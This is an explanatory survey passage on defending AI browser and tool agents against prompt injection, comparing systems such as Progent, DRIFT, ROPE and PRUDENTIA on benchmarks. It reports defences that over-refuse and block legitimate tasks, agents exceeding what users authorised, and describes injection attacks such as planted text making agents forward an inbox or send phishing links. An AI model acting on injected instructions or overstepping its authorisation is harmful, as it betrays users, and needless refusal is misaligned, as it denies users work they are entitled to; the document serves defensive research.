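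An attacker cannot cause these mistakes, because the selecting model never reads web pages. To exploit one, the attacker would need to reach the agent during a task for which the model happened to grant a useful permission. The user might also notice the mistake in the dialog, depending on how carefully they read it.

ceLLMate is meant to refuse vague requests, such as "Purchase a coffee maker", which names no site, and grant them no permissions. However, the models wrongly guessed a site in 0.7 to 3.7% of such cases. ceLLMate also refuses requests to follow whatever instructions a page contains, so action-open tasks aren't possible here either.

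### Who writes the permissions

ceLLMate's developers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand. It covers 51 actions, which they identified from the code that assigns each request to a function. They compare the work to writing documentation for programmers and expect sites to do it to protect their users. Otherwise, outsiders could do it, much as volunteers maintain the EasyList filters for ad blockers. Someone must also update the file when the site changes. If an action is missing from the sitemap, the user is no better protected against it than without ceLLMate. The extension also doesn't check WebSockets, a channel many sites use for live updates.

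The paper argues against waiting for sites to offer agents dedicated tools, because even basic encryption took about two decades to reach most websites. Sitemaps are less work for sites to provide, but waiting for sites to adopt them has the same problem.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler file, agent-permissions.json. A site owner could use it to forbid clicks on certain elements, require human confirmation before an agent follows a link, or limit posts to ten an hour. Compliance is voluntary, as with robots.txt, the 1994 convention that major search engines follow and many data scrapers ignore. The file is meant to let sites admit well-behaved agents instead of blocking all agents. It doesn't protect users from a hijacked agent unless separate software enforces the rules.

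Sites have been slow to adopt even established protections, so *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents a system, INTACT, that doesn't need files written by sites. INTACT relies on what a browser can already work out about a page, such as whether an element is a link or plain text and which company's script created it. By default, browsers treat anything a script adds to a page as the site's own content. On 1,270 real home pages, this default missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed. INTACT instead records which script is responsible for each element.

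It then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of earlier steps that contains no page text. Ordinary code permits only actions the element supports and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. Instructions planted in one element therefore cannot make the agent click a button elsewhere on the page.

Iqbal tested this on 1,091 of the pages with a model instructed to obey injected text. Attacks got into 73.1% of the plans when the model read the whole page at once. They got into 12.8% of INTACT's plans, where they could at most trigger a request for the user's approval. Without attacks, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no approval.

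The main drawback is slower planning, which took 83.2 seconds per task instead of 2.5 because it required 55 model calls instead of one. Iqbal reports that isolating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks. A language model judge rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans as unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the whole-page plans, and its ratings were inconclusive for about a third of each set. INTACT also trusts whatever the site's server delivers, which on many shopping sites includes customer reviews, so the agent could follow a link in a review without asking.

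*Prismata* also works without the site's help and limits the agent to what its task needs. For each control (a button, link or field), a model receives the user's task and the chain of page elements containing the control, then decides whether the task requires that control. Software disables the controls the task doesn't require and hides untrusted content it doesn't need. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages, only 1.2% were in the chain of a control, where they could influence the model's decision.

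In tests with GPT-5.4-mini and three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's success rate on ordinary WebArena tasks fell only slightly, from 29.9% to 26.6%. But this agent failed most tasks even without a defence, so the loss may not be as small for an agent that can do the harder ones.

### Access to part of a calendar

An agent asked to find a free day in June does not need to see July. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes permissions at this level of detail. Each one pairs a resource, such as "June 2026" in a calendar, with an action, such as reading. When the agent attempts an access, the software takes the resources it needs, subtracts those the user has granted for that action, and allows the access if nothing remains. Permission to read all of 2026 therefore covers June, but permission to read June does not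 allow the agent to add an event.

In the browser, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts before the agent receives the page. In a demonstration with Outlook, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could see that month, but July and the button for saving events stayed covered. On Expedia, an agent that could search for flights needed a second permission to book a particular flight and a third to read the user's credit card details. Sharma and Grossman report only such demonstrations, so AC4A's effect on task completion is unknown.

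AC4A's Outlook file was written without Microsoft's involvement, which shows that outsiders can write these files. AC4A calls the need to write and maintain them its most significant practical limitation, because a redesign of the page can make a file obsolete. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible. Even a correct file can reveal too much, since a June event marked "weekly" suggests what is happening in July.

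ceLLMate can express a condition such as "check out if the total is under 200 dollars", which AC4A cannot yet do. But unlike AC4A, ceLLMate can only allow or block whole requests, so it cannot hide one month of a calendar when a single request loads two. AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them. An agent with permission to change one appointment could later delete another on the same day.

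It is hard to say which of these systems gives the best protection for the least inconvenience. The tests described here used different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so their percentages cannot be used to rank the systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and delay as well as prevented attacks.

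### Giving the agent less information

Limiting what an agent knows also limits what it can disclose by accident. A permission to search Amazon allows a search for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" as well as one for "glucose test strips". *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of oversharing when no attacker is involved. The research came out of an internship at Brave, which makes a browser with its own AI agent.

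The researchers wrote 180 shopping tasks for the live Amazon and eBay sites. Each task came with a chat history, an email or a description that mixed useful facts about an invented user with irrelevant ones. Two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, attempted every task with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, for a total of 1,080 runs. Another model then checked each action for irrelevant facts that the site could observe or infer.

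Agents overshared in every configuration, often without typing anything. On Amazon, Browser-Use with GPT-4o directly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through actions such as choosing a filter or clicking a product, and 182 times through text. A check that covers only what the agent types would miss most of these disclosures.

In a further test, Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts before the agent started. Browser-Use's success rate rose in five of six combinations of site and prompt style, by 6.7 to 17.9 percentage points, and fell by 3.3 points in the sixth. AutoGen's rate rose in two combinations and otherwise stayed the same. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* concludes that privacy and usefulness are "allies".

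The results support the weaker claim that an agent can often do without irrelevant information. The paper reports that Browser-Use's overall success rate rose from 73.4% to 99.4%, but the paper's breakdown implies a starting point of about 92%. The model running Browser-Use also judged whether the agent had succeeded. All three models are now old.

In a small test with 13 invented users, instructing the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the information worked better, but the researchers had already labelled the irrelevant facts by hand. For a real user's mailbox, someone or something would have to make that judgement for each task.

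## Rules set for each task, and tasks that change along the way

Deciding what an agent needs is easiest when the user's request settles everything, and most tests of agent defences use requests of that kind. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, went through AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and found that only six require replanning. In the other 91, the agent can predict its actions from the request. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, for example, it will read the file and then send money. A defence can hold the agent to this first plan and still look useful. (Costa and colleagues counted 20 data-dependent tasks in the same benchmark, but they asked whether the planner must see outside content, which can be necessary even when the sequence of actions is predictable.)

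AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores every instruction in outside content loses little usefulness on this benchmark. On real websites, people routinely follow such instructions, for instance when a checkout page tells them to log in first.

### Sixty tasks that need a new plan

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 20 each for shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a bank may hold a payment of more than 500 dollars until the agent enters a one-time password from the user's inbox. When an upload to GitHub fails, the error message includes an instruction to download the latest version first. In some tasks, the user leaves the whole plan to someone else, for instance by asking the agent to follow the instructions in John's email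 about a code repository.

The average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, with 33 tools to choose from, compared with 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an advertisement on a web page. AgentDojo puts some injections in the main text of an honest person's website, so it is unclear whether the owner or an attacker wrote them.

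Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. The results therefore show how each defence performs with no user to approve actions. The table's figures are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a trained model based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
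|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompting | Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Prompting | Marking untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Filter | ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Filter | PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Limits on actions | Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
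| Limits on actions | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limits on actions | Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Limits on actions | DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

The defences that stopped nearly all attacks also blocked most of the agents' legitimate work. ProtectAI and PIGuard could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 interfered little when there was no attack, but under attack it discarded entire tool results and still let through more than a quarter of the attacks. Tool Filter selects tools at the start, so it removed some that turned out to be needed later.

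Li and colleagues consider Meta-SecAlign the most practical of these defences, but its effect on security is hard to measure here. The undefended Llama model had an attack success rate of 11.9% but completed only 10.0% of the tasks, and an agent that fails at most of the user's tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's goals too. Security training is also unlikely to explain a rise in utility from 10.0% to 55.0%.

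The same defences perform quite differently on AgentDojo. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defence, reports results there with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 88.7% of tasks, compared with 87.6% for Progent and 76.3% each for DRIFT and CaMeL. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of 12 models.

The problem persists with better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks with no defence, but only 28.3% with DRIFT and 16.7% with Progent. DRIFT cut GPT-5.1's completion rate from 61.7% to 1.7%. These models hardly seemed to need a defence. Against undefended Sonnet 4.5, the standard attack succeeded in only 0.9% of cases, and attacks adapted to the benchmark's scenarios succeeded in 3.0%. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models.

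### How Progent loosens its rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy made of rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as tool results come in. Their main example is an action-open request:

1. The user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
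2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new permissions to read emails, look up the Slack account and post to Slack.
3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection that asks for the inbox to go to a stranger. If the injection fools the model, it proposes permission to send email.

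An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the old rules with the proposed ones. Let P be the set of calls allowed before the change and P′ the set allowed after it. If P′ ⊆ P, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically, as with the limit on Slack messages. If P′ contains a call that was not in P, someone or something must approve the change. So the set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

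The solver can establish that the rules have become looser, but not whether the user would want that. Permission to post to Slack and permission to send email both come from text in an email, but only one of them serves the user. Progent lets the operator choose who approves such changes. Refusing them all stops both the attack and the user's task, while approving them all makes the guarantee meaningless. A person could tell which changes serve the user, and Shi and colleagues expect this to take little effort because only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. That figure is probably low largely because AgentDojo's tasks are predictable. Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while preserving utility.

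*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results might lead Progent's update step to loosen the rules. The solver catches this if the approver is careful. The paper also notes that Progent leaves the agent's text answers unprotected because it checks only tool calls.

On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that with so many tools available, the model often assigned the wrong permissions. These mistakes built up over a long task until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

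### DRIFT's plan and its exceptions

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter policy. Before the agent reads anything, a planning model turns the request into the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the task, and lists the values each call should have and where they should come from. This checklist can catch attacks that use the right tool for the wrong purpose. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, an injected booking from London to New York matches the sequence but not the checklist.

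Because plans change, DRIFT allows some unplanned tool calls. It sorts tools into those that read, those that write and those that involve a third party, such as a tool that sends email. An unplanned call that only reads goes ahead. For any other unplanned call, a model judges whether it fits the user's intention. If the model accepts the call, DRIFT adds it to the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user. In the published tests, asking the user counted as a refusal.

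Another model looks through tool results and removes instructions that conflict with the user's request. This gives DRIFT some protection against attacks that need no tool call, such as planted text that makes the agent recommend a particular hotel.

DRIFT's fixed plan is therefore deterministic only until the agent departs from it. After that, security depends on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced attack success from 30.7% to 1.4%, and its utility without an attack was 18.9 percentage points higher than CaMeL's.

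On AgentDyn, the judging model tends to be too cautious. For example, when John's email asks the agent to clone a repository, that step departs from the plan, and the user's own request doesn't mention cloning. A more lenient judge would complete more tasks but would also be easier to fool. Attackers can already exploit the judge to some extent. When Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to adapt injections to DRIFT, the attack success rate against DRIFT on AgentDyn rose from 3.2% to 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B.

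### ROPE restricts sources instead of steps

ROPE, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, lets the agent take steps in any order and change its plan, but restricts where the values of sensitive parameters may come from. A parameter is sensitive if an attacker could do harm by choosing its value, as with the payee of a transfer or the new owner of a repository. ROPE requires a list of these parameters, which depends only on the tools and so is the same for every task. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the list from the tool descriptions and gave each parameter a default rule. Ma and colleagues then reviewed the list.

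| Rule | Values it accepts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Those in the user's request or account identity | New passwords |
| Sourced | The same, plus those from an authenticated source the user named | Payees, email recipients |
| Record | Those in the request or the user's own protected records | Products at checkout |
| Constant, or one of a set | Only those fixed for this task | Targets the user names |
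| Explicit | None, unless the user named the target | Deleting a repository |
| Destination | Any file path outside system and password folders | Saving a download |
| Free | Any | Values the request leaves open |

When a task arrives, a model called the router adapts these defaults. It reads the request, the list of parameters, and trusted facts about the user's account, but never any tool results. It identifies which sources the user has named and which defaults don't suit the task. For example, if the user asks the agent to set up the meeting that Carol described in an email, the router adds Carol's address as a source and allows the meeting's title to come from it.

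As the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of everything the agent reads. An email from Carol's verified address counts as Carol's. In a list of past orders, the order numbers count as the user's own data, but the product descriptions do not, because sellers wrote them. An unsigned file or web page counts as entirely untrusted, even if the user named it, because the software can't tell who wrote which part.

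Before any call that changes something, the code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in the sources its rule accepts. A web address in a trusted email does not authorise a shorter address that forms part of the longer one. If an argument is a list, such as several recipients, every item has to pass. Read-only calls always go ahead. The rules stay fixed for the whole task, but the agent can use new values as soon as a trusted source supplies them.

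An earlier system, Conseca, also writes its rules from trusted text alone. But its rules describe what a value should look like, so an attacker's account number passes if it has the expected format.

### The origin guarantee and its three assumptions

ROPE's guarantee, that a value found only in text an attacker could write never gets through, covers every parameter with a prompt, sourced or record rule. Beyond the general threat model, the proof assumes three things about the system:

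- The information about origins is true. If the platform says that Carol wrote an email, she did.
- The user's records contain only values with a trusted origin.
- The list of sensitive parameters is complete. If someone forgets a parameter, the guarantee does not cover it.

The agent itself could break the second assumption. For example, it could save an attacker's account number among the user's regular payees and later read it back as the user's own data. Ma and colleagues therefore require a check whenever a tool writes to a record. The rule for the new value must be at least as strict as any rule that might later accept the value from that record. The records stay clean if they start clean and every write meets this condition.

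The proof also shows that rewording an injection cannot change the verdict on a given value, because neither the router nor the final check interprets untrusted text. Persuasive wording can still affect the agent, which might choose the wrong value from a trusted source or use the right value for the wrong purpose.

The first assumption is also more demanding than it looks, because ROPE labels an entire email by its sender. If Carol forwards a stranger's message, an account number in that message would count as coming from Carol.

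### Returning a summary to Lily

One AgentDyn task shows how these designs differ. Lily has emailed the user a link to a shared document. The user asks the agent to download the document, summarise it and email the summary to Lily. The request doesn't include the link or her email address.

DRIFT's planner had to fill in its checklist from the request alone, so it guessed an address for Lily. The agent later found the real address in her email, but DRIFT blocked it because it did not match the checklist. The summary went to the guessed address.

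*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, which combines isolated agents, separate processing of untrusted data and guardrails against misuse of the agent's permissions. PFI hides untrusted content from the planner. In this task, the planner saw placeholders instead of addresses, much as the planner in FIDES sees variable names. PFI's planner picked the wrong placeholder and sent the summary to the user.

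ROPE's router listed Lily and the document service as sources. The link and Lily's address came from those sources, so the final check accepted them and the agent completed the task.

In a second task, the user wanted to send a list of SSH keys to Alice, whose address was in the inbox. PFI's planner couldn't see the address, so it invented one and sent the keys there. No attacker was involved in either task, yet private information went to an address a model had made up. Blocking or hiding a correct value can itself create a security problem if the agent can guess a replacement.

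Ma and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate ROPE's strengths. ROPE also had an advantage because its router can receive the user's contact directory as trusted information, while DRIFT's planner worked only from the request. Some of the difference may therefore come from the directory rather than the design of the rules.

### ROPE's results on AgentDyn

When there was no attack, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks without a defense, 22 with ROPE, 11 with DRIFT and 4 with Progent.

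| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ma and colleagues report that ROPE retains 84% of an undefended agent's utility with GPT-4o, its best result, and 59% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time with each of the four agent models, none of which is recent. ROPE's advantage was clearest on parameter-open requests, where it completed an average of 44.2% of tasks, compared with 24.2% for DRIFT.

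ROPE also withstood stronger attacks. Injections that AutoDojo adapted to ROPE succeeded hardly more often than the standard ones. Another set of attacks, tested in AgentDojo's environments, spread the attacker's goal across emails, calendar entries and files so that no single text looked suspicious. These attacks succeeded in 71.0% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini, 10.7% against DRIFT and 8.7% against Progent. None succeeded against ROPE, because spreading an attack over several documents does not change where the attacker's value comes from.

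The router accounts for much of ROPE's usefulness. Ma and colleagues replaced it with fixed policies and kept everything else the same. The agent completed only 18.3% of tasks when every sensitive value had to come from the request. It completed 35.0% when any value it had read was acceptable, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. With the default rules alone, it completed 25.0% and stopped every attack.

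These results also depend on having a good router. The router here, Claude Opus 4.8, is a much stronger model than the agents it was protecting. With three cheaper routers, utility fell to between 20.0% and 23.3%, not far above DRIFT's 18.3%. The cheaper routers also loosened more of the default rules. Gemini-3-Flash loosened defaults 67 times over the 60 tasks, while Opus did so twice, and the attack success rate with Gemini-3-Flash rose to 5.8%. An operator can forbid the router to loosen any default. This brought the attack success rate down to zero for every router, but left the cheaper ones with a utility of only 15.0% to 18.3%.

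In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) separate the quality of the rules from their enforcement in diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. They apply the rules at every revision. No attack succeeded when the researchers supplied ideal rules for each task. When a model had to infer the rules from the request, the result depended on how well it inferred them.

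### What ROPE leaves open

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks in AgentDyn and AgentDojo that succeeded against ROPE with the standard injections. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which ROPE does not check. One such answer recommended the attacker's hotel.

In another 21 cases, the agent used an approved channel to send harmful text. In one, the user asked for a summary of an article to go to Alice, and text planted in the article made the agent send her a phishing link. The recipient was correct, and ROPE has no rule for the wording of a message, which can legitimately be almost anything. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set by content that the attacker could also write.

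None of these cases breaks the guarantee, but they are common enough to matter. Attacks against ROPE succeeded 3.7% to 4.6% of the time on AgentDojo, about as often as against other strong defences and much more often than on AgentDyn.

ROPE can stop an agent from completing a task even when there is no attack. In one AgentDyn task, the user names the electricity supplier's website and asks the agent to download the bill there and pay it according to the bill's instructions. The supplier's account number appears only in the bill, which has no signature. ROPE still refuses the payment because it can't distinguish the real account number from one that an attacker might have put in the same place.

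This kind of refusal accounts for most of the work ROPE blocks. In the runs without attacks, the agents failed 215 of 411 tasks, and ROPE had refused a call in 96 of these. In 83 of the 96, the right value was available only in content an attacker could have written. In another ten, the agent had worded something, such as the title of a calendar event, differently from the user. The undefended agent also failed most of the tasks that failed without a refusal.

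Better information from websites would reduce these losses. If the supplier signed its bills, ROPE could treat the supplier as a named source. The user could also look up the account number and include it in the request, but that would remove much of the reason for delegating the task.

Action-open requests are difficult in a different way. ROPE can let an agent follow John's email because the user named John and the mail system can verify the sender. It completed the GitHub task with John's instructions, whereas DRIFT refused to clone the repository and PFI's planner couldn't find the email. But ROPE checks only the values of the calls that follow, not whether the user would have wanted each of John's instructions carried out. AgentDyn has eight action-open tasks, and none of the four models completed three of them, so it provides little evidence about how well ROPE handles such requests.

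*APEX* has a related limit. Before the agent reads anything, its defence turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and how the agent may determine each value. The contract can express "pay the supplier with the highest outstanding balance" before anyone knows which supplier that is, but it cannot fully express "do the to-dos in this email", because the permitted effects are unknown until the agent reads the email. *APEX* suggests that such requests need explicit limits on who may give instructions and which actions they may authorise, and the user's approval for any change to those limits.

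### Rules for a command line

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE all need tools with names and separate arguments. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that have only a command line, where one line of text may read a file, install software and send data to a server. Its benchmark, published in October 2026, has 40 tasks, such as fixing a program or deploying a system, and 56 attack scenarios. The attacker's text can be in a file, a file name, or a program's settings or output.

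One adaptation of Progent splits each command into its operations and destinations, then checks them against a list of permissions derived from the request. It was tested on 200 combinations of task and attack for each model.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% |
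| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded |

Progent reduced utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility figures, and it did not measurably improve security on any of the five models. A simplified version of CaMeL, which kept only the idea of fixing a policy before the agent reads untrusted text, did not improve security either, though it usually reduced utility less.

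Of these added defences, only Meta-SecAlign measurably helped. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on especially vulnerable tasks, written instructions to ignore embedded orders reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Neither result covers attacks that adapt to the defence, and Meta-SecAlign has done far worse against those.

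Nguyen and colleagues caution that their conclusions about Progent and CaMeL apply to these command-line adaptations and not to every version of either system. The scoring also calls for caution. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged an attack successful if the injection had influenced the agent's decisions, even if the attack had no concrete effect, so an attempt that Progent blocked could count as a success for the attacker. Ma and colleagues had corrected the scoring of three attacker goals in their own tests for much the same reason, since counting attempts as successes makes every defence that blocks actions look worse than it is.

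The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may also be misleading. In the main part of the study, a spending limit cut many of that model's undefended runs short, so some attacks had no chance to succeed. The loss of utility is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how the judge counts a blocked attack, and it resembles what happened to Progent on AgentDyn.

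## Asking the user to approve

When a policy blocks something the user wants, most systems pause the agent, show the user the action and wait for a yes or no. Progent needs these answers to loosen its rules, and SPIDES needs them to finish data-dependent tasks. In tests of *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell that tracks labels on data, the share of knowledge tasks the agent completed fell from 88.2% to 58.8% when every approval request was refused.

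This solution is weak because people stop reading prompts that come too often, a habit known as approval fatigue. Even if a policy enforces its rules perfectly, the user may then approve exceptions without reading them.

### How people answer approval prompts

The largest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a dialog gives them something to think about.

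Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier, and the testers were not risking their own projects. But even if developers refused three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve more than half.

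Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that never shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user's settings approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. Software that turns repeated approvals into standing permissions could therefore permit actions that the user doesn't trust the agent to take.

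Auto mode uses a classifier, which doesn't tire as a user does, and it blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. But the classifier is a heuristic defence, and in an earlier test on 52 real actions that exceeded what a user had authorised, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

### Counting approvals on both sides

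If approvals take up the user's attention, a comparison between agents should count them. Kolluri and colleagues, who built PRUDENTIA at Microsoft, criticize earlier studies for scoring guarded agents with no human help, so that every blocked action counted against them, while scoring unguarded agents as if someone had approved everything. Yet products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before taking consequential actions because their developers don't trust the model to act alone.

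Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of calls in that run that need a person's approval. An agent without labels needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with labels needs it only for calls that break a policy.

- The approval load is the sum of v(τᵢ) over the tasks the agent completes.
- The completion rate at k, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τᵢ) ≤ k.

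TCR@0 measures what the agent can do without user approval. TCR@∞, which sets no limit on approvals, is ordinary utility. The five invented tasks below show how the measures work.

| Invented task | Approvals, agent without labels | Approvals, agent with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Find the time of a meeting | 0 | 0 |
| Pay rent to an account given in the request | 1 | 0 |
| Answer three emails | 3 | 1 |
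| Work through a to-do list | 4 | 4 |
| Book a hotel | 2, then fails | 2, then fails |

The approval load is 0 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 without labels and 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 with them. With no approvals, the agent without labels completes one task in five (20%) and the agent with labels completes two (40%). With at most one approval per task, the rates are 40% and 60%. With at most four, both agents reach 80%. The older method would have compared 80% for the unguarded agent with 40% for the guarded one, making the labels appear to halve the agent's usefulness.

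The argument is convincing for anyone who would otherwise approve each action. It is less convincing for someone who would accept the risk of letting a well-trained model run unattended, because that person gets the higher completion rate without answering any prompts.

The load also has to be read alongside the completion rate, because it leaves out approvals from failed tasks, such as the two for the hotel. An agent that completes fewer tasks can therefore have a lower load. Kolluri and colleagues justify the exclusion by noting that agents in failed runs mostly kept repeating blocked actions, and a user would soon give up on such a run. Each approval also counts as one, whether the user has to check a single payment or read a long document.

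A low approval count is also of little use if the defence doesn't request approval when it should. In the SPIDES study, Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard, which requests approval only when data crosses from one site to another. It needed an average of 0.22 approvals per completed task, compared with 1.84 for SPIDES, but 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against it, depending on the model. The researchers then made every defence request approval often enough to give the same protection. With a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard on all five models.

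### How PRUDENTIA plans around the rules

PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planner in variables. The FIDES planner doesn't know the policies, so it may open a variable it doesn't need, which can cause its next payment to be blocked. PRUDENTIA's planner gets the policy for each tool in the tool's description and tracks the label on its context. Its instructions tell it to call a planning tool before opening a variable, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. Ordinary code still enforces the policies, so a bad plan can cause extra approval prompts but can't suppress a required one.

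As in FIDES, the planner can often do without opening the variable. If it has to read the contents, it has two options:

1. It can open the variable and taint its context. Every later consequential action then needs the user's approval.
2. It can ask the user to endorse the data. If the user agrees, the software relabels the data as trusted, the context stays clean and later actions can go ahead without a prompt.

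Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email containing a ten-item to-do list, each item requiring a consequential action. The user makes one decision if they endorse the email, but ten if it is read without endorsement, one for each action.

Endorsement doesn't always mean fewer interruptions for the user. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The planner determined that nothing consequential would follow, so it opened the appointment descriptions without endorsement and finished the task with no prompts. Asking for endorsement would have added an unnecessary prompt.

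PRUDENTIA has no matching option for secrecy that would let the user approve private data for release once and for all. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The user instead decides separately on each call that would release private data.

### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

The table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced. All four agents nominally had the same level of protection, because the basic agent asked the user before every consequential action.

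| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With no limit | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

Labels alone reduced the number of approvals by a third without changing what the agent could do. PRUDENTIA needed roughly one approval for every four tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about four for every five. But a single approval per task removes much of the basic agent's disadvantage, because AgentDojo's tasks are short. The differences could be larger on longer tasks.

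The planning also requires a capable model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than the 50.3% for FIDES, and its load was three times as high (23.8 compared with 7.8). With GPT-5, the newest model tested, PRUDENTIA's load was only 7.3, compared with 41.3 for FIDES and 52.0 for the basic agent. Because of its extra instructions and planning steps, PRUDENTIA used about three to five times as many input tokens as FIDES on o3-mini, although most of them were cached and therefore cheaper.

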